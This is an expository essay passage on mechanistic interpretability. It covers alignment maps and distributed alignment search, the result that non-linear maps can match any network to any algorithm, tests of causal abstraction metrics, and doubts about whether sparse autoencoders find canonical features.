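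and the network outputs (3 × g1 + g2) / 5, which works out to S + c. The neurons hold 9 and 3 for the input 1, 2, 3, and 25 and 10 for the input 4, 5, 8. Swapping g1 alone gives an output of 15.6, and swapping g2 alone gives 7.4, so neither neuron carries a + b.

But we can recover both quantities from the neurons, since S = (g1 + 2 × g2) / 5 and c = (2 × g1 − g2) / 5. We convert the activations to S and c, change S from 3 to 9, leave c at 3, and convert back. Both neurons now hold 15, and the output is 12, as *left first* predicts.

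An alignment map is a function that translates activations into new coordinates. It has to be reversible so that we can turn the edited coordinates back into activations. This one is also linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

In a real network nobody knows the weights in advance, so researchers learn them, usually by a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a simple causal model, and decide how many of the new coordinates will hold each of its variables.
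2. Start with an arbitrary map and use it to make swaps between many pairs of inputs.
3. Compare the network's outputs with those the simple model predicts, and adjust the map to make the predicted outputs more likely. The network itself stays frozen.
4. Measure the accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

Geiger and some of his colleagues had earlier used this method on a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects, each either matching or mismatched, and has to judge whether both pairs are of the same kind. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. The obvious procedure is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. In a small network trained on the task, the researchers couldn't find these intermediate results in any group of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activations.

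Step 3 also introduces a problem. Training optimizes the map to produce whatever outputs the simple model predicts, so a flexible enough map might do part of the computation itself.

### Any network, any algorithm

Even with a linear map, we can find a variable that the network doesn't seem to use. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which hold a + b, c, and a copy of a. The network outputs (a + b) + c and doesn't use the copy, so it clearly adds a and b first. But we can choose a map whose coordinates are b + c, a and c, because b + c equals (a + b) − a + c. If we now paste in 13 for b + c and leave a at 1 and c at 3, inverting the map sets the neuron that held a + b to 11, and the output is 14. This works for every pair of inputs, so *right first* passes the test perfectly, as does *left first*. We can't choose between the two using interventions alone, as with the two sets of variables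 in Eberhardt's example of underdetermination.

Without the copy of a, no map could have recovered b + c from the activations. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 3) would have produced identical activations, although b + c is 5 for the first and 6 for the second.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If an alignment map can be any reversible function, then any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

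- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as they do for texts and digital images.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- From each layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the usual kind of network in language models, almost certainly loses no information about its input while its weights are still random. But they acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in some networks.

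The proof relies on a layer having uncountably many possible activation patterns, while a countable set of inputs can produce only countably many. The map can therefore give each pattern that occurs a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, because anything the algorithm computes from the input can be worked out from that coordinate.

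A swap combines a coordinate from one code with the remaining coordinates of another, and no ordinary run produces this mixture. We can therefore make the map translate it into any unused pattern, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough such patterns, because a tiny change to a pattern doesn't change the network's answer. Choosing patterns this way in effect makes the map a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. In the adding example, the map sends the mixture to a pattern that makes the network output 12 if we want to confirm *left first*, or 14 if we want to confirm *right first*.

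### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. To test whether this is possible, Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks as non-linear maps.

On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps found the intermediate results much less accurately in the last of three layers than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores them. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

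The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy, even though those models could not do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

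Two results show that the problem has limits. One of the algorithms for the object task copies the first object and works out the answer from that copy, and no map scored much above 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since a map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training examples but no more than 55% of 1.28 million.

The other result suggests that the perfect scores on the untrained model depended on memorizing facts about particular names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names for the test, the maps for the untrained model failed. Those for the trained model still worked, perfectly if they were non-linear and reasonably well if they were linear.

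### Which maps and interventions should count?

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, a system can count as carrying out far too many computations. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also reflect the causal relations among the system's parts. Geiger and colleagues recognize that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even to mappings that meet such causal requirements.

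They illustrate the problem with a rival circuit for the task with two pairs. One component checks whether the objects in the first pair match. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No component checks the second pair separately, but a map can still recover whether it matches, because it does exactly when the final answer agrees with the check on the first pair. Interventions under this map are strange, because to set the first pair's result without changing anything else, an experimenter has to fix one component and also rewrite the rule that the other follows.

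Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the rival circuit carries out the obvious procedure, in a minimal sense, because the procedure correctly predicts the effect of every translated intervention. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Similarly, Woodward holds that "the tile was scarlet" is a true but poor explanation of the pecking.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If she really checks each pair and compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. They cite work in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead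 of Canadian dollars.

This seems the right standard, and the experiment with new names supports it, because it revealed the problem with the maps for the untrained model. But how well it can distinguish between maps depends on what is new. In the adding network, both maps are exact for every possible input, so testing new numbers would never separate *left first* from *right first*. Further training might separate them, because if it erased the unused copy of a, the map for b + c would stop working but the map for a + b would not.

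Geiger and colleagues also consider imperfect matches. Suppose a network compares the shapes in each pair but treats one pair of different shapes as the same. A causal model with this exception built into its variable would fit the network better. They suggest that the simpler model may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake and may be a better guide to new cases. If so, we can't find the right level of detail just by maximizing accuracy.

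### For and against linear maps

The simplest way to avoid the triviality result is to allow only linear maps. The next layer of a network can easily read information stored linearly, so a linear map is more likely to find what the network can use. Researchers have also used linear maps to locate variables for many tasks, including arithmetic and recalling facts. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable that only a non-linear map could find.

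The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. The network saw three pairs of objects and had to say whether the middle pair matched along with at least one of the others. There are two ways to compute this:

- *two combinations*: check whether the first and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answer yes if either check succeeds;
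- *middle pair separately*: check the middle pair, check whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and answer yes if both checks succeed.

The researchers trained some networks to use one procedure and some to use the other, then tested each network for both. These are approximate accuracies at the layer where they had trained the network to store the intermediate results:

| Procedure the network learned | Linear map, right procedure | Linear map, wrong procedure | Non-linear map, either procedure |
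|---|---|---|---|
| Two combinations | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Middle pair separately | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right procedure, but non-linear maps did not, even though the researchers scored the maps on held-out examples. This case favored linear maps, however, because the researchers had trained the network to represent each variable in its own set of neurons.

The argument against requiring linearity is that networks may not store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of the activations to encode each symbol and their size to encode its position. A linear map can't separate the two. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss such variables and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't have them. She also couldn't use her results as evidence that networks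 store information linearly, since she assumed it.

Linear maps can also be too permissive. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the answer. A linear map was also enough to confirm the wrong order in the adding network with the spare copy of *a*. Requiring linearity therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but there is no agreed way to trade one off against the other.

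### Testing the tests

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests which measures of a match can be trusted. It compares over thirty of them on ten simulated systems for which the right high-level explanation is known. The systems include a gas of particles that obeys the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, and a 1970s computer chip described by both its transistors and its instructions. For each system, the paper also includes wrong explanations, made for example by altering the high-level model or the map.

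Measures that only compare outputs, or only check what information is present, did not reliably separate right explanations from wrong ones. Measures based on interventions did best. The researchers then planted six subtler errors in small systems:

| Measure | Planted errors detected |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 2 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, testing only the variables in the explanation | 4 of 6 |
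| Causal abstraction error, also testing what the explanation leaves out | 6 of 6 |

The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error, is the average difference between the high-level model's predictions and the system's behavior under random interventions, often on several variables at once.

Interchange accuracy's poor score matters because the experiments with alignment maps rely on this metric. It checks only the output, so the intermediate variables can be wrong without affecting the result. It also never intervenes on parts of the system that the explanation omits. Suppose our adding network has another neuron that is zero for every input we try but would add to the total if it were active. Swapping the intermediate sum would never reveal this neuron's effect, but putting random values into the neurons we left out would.

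The new measure usually detected a wrong explanation within about 30 interventions, though rare errors take more. In one test, small transformers ranked the numbers in a list, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. This case is rarer in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. The size of the transformer made little difference.

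The perfect score is encouraging, but Méloux and colleagues built both the benchmark and the measure, and they set the thresholds for passing after looking at the results. They also wrote every correct map by hand. In practice researchers have to find the map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure doesn't prevent a contrived one. Their maps must assign each variable its own separate group of low-level parts, which would exclude the map for b + c in the adding network, but also the rotation that revealed the intermediate results in the network trained on pairs of objects.

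### Features without labels

All these methods start with a variable that a researcher has proposed, as did the steering experiments on sycophancy. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without such proposals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers train it to minimize

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for using many directions at once

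where λ sets how much the penalty counts. They then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it stands for. Many directions turn out to have a recognizable meaning, and researchers call them features. Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features, which would settle the question of grain.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders find a single correct set of features. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the features change with it. In one earlier study, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

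Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, then added features from the larger dictionaries to the smaller ones. Some of the added features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others increased it because the smaller dictionary already contained much the same information in another form.

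Larger dictionaries combine features as well as dividing broad ones into narrower ones. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for every combination, so it needs only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favors the nine combinations, although they contain no new information. Leask and colleagues found real cases of combined features by training a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary. For example, it broke down a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

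They conclude that the choice of size is subjective and advise researchers to try several to see which suits the task. That fits what we saw with prompts, where the right grouping depended on the effect. If the rest of the network responds only to color, "blue square" is as needlessly specific as "scarlet". But an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations with few features, regardless of how those features affect the output, so there is no reason to expect it to find the level of detail that matters for a given behavior.

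*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this with a mathematical argument that the training objective can cause splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that a split may improve the dictionary's score without revealing anything about the network, and reports finding no study that shows separate causal roles for the split features it discusses. A natural next step would be to intervene on each of the three base64 features and check whether they change the model's output in different ways.

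Dictionaries that are too small may instead merge features that tend to occur together, a problem that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes as getting worse as the dictionary shrinks. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) looked for merging in 200 dictionaries trained on artificial data with 256 known features and found none, though it found splitting in 5 of the 20 dictionaries with 512 entries. But none of the 200 recovered all the true features, and only 44 recovered even one, so the lack of merging may be weak evidence about dictionaries that work better.

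The size of the dictionary can also affect how important a feature seems. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a larger dictionary may spread one concept over several features, each with only a fraction of the concept's effect. A researcher who tests features one at a time and ignores weak effects could then conclude that the concept has no effect.
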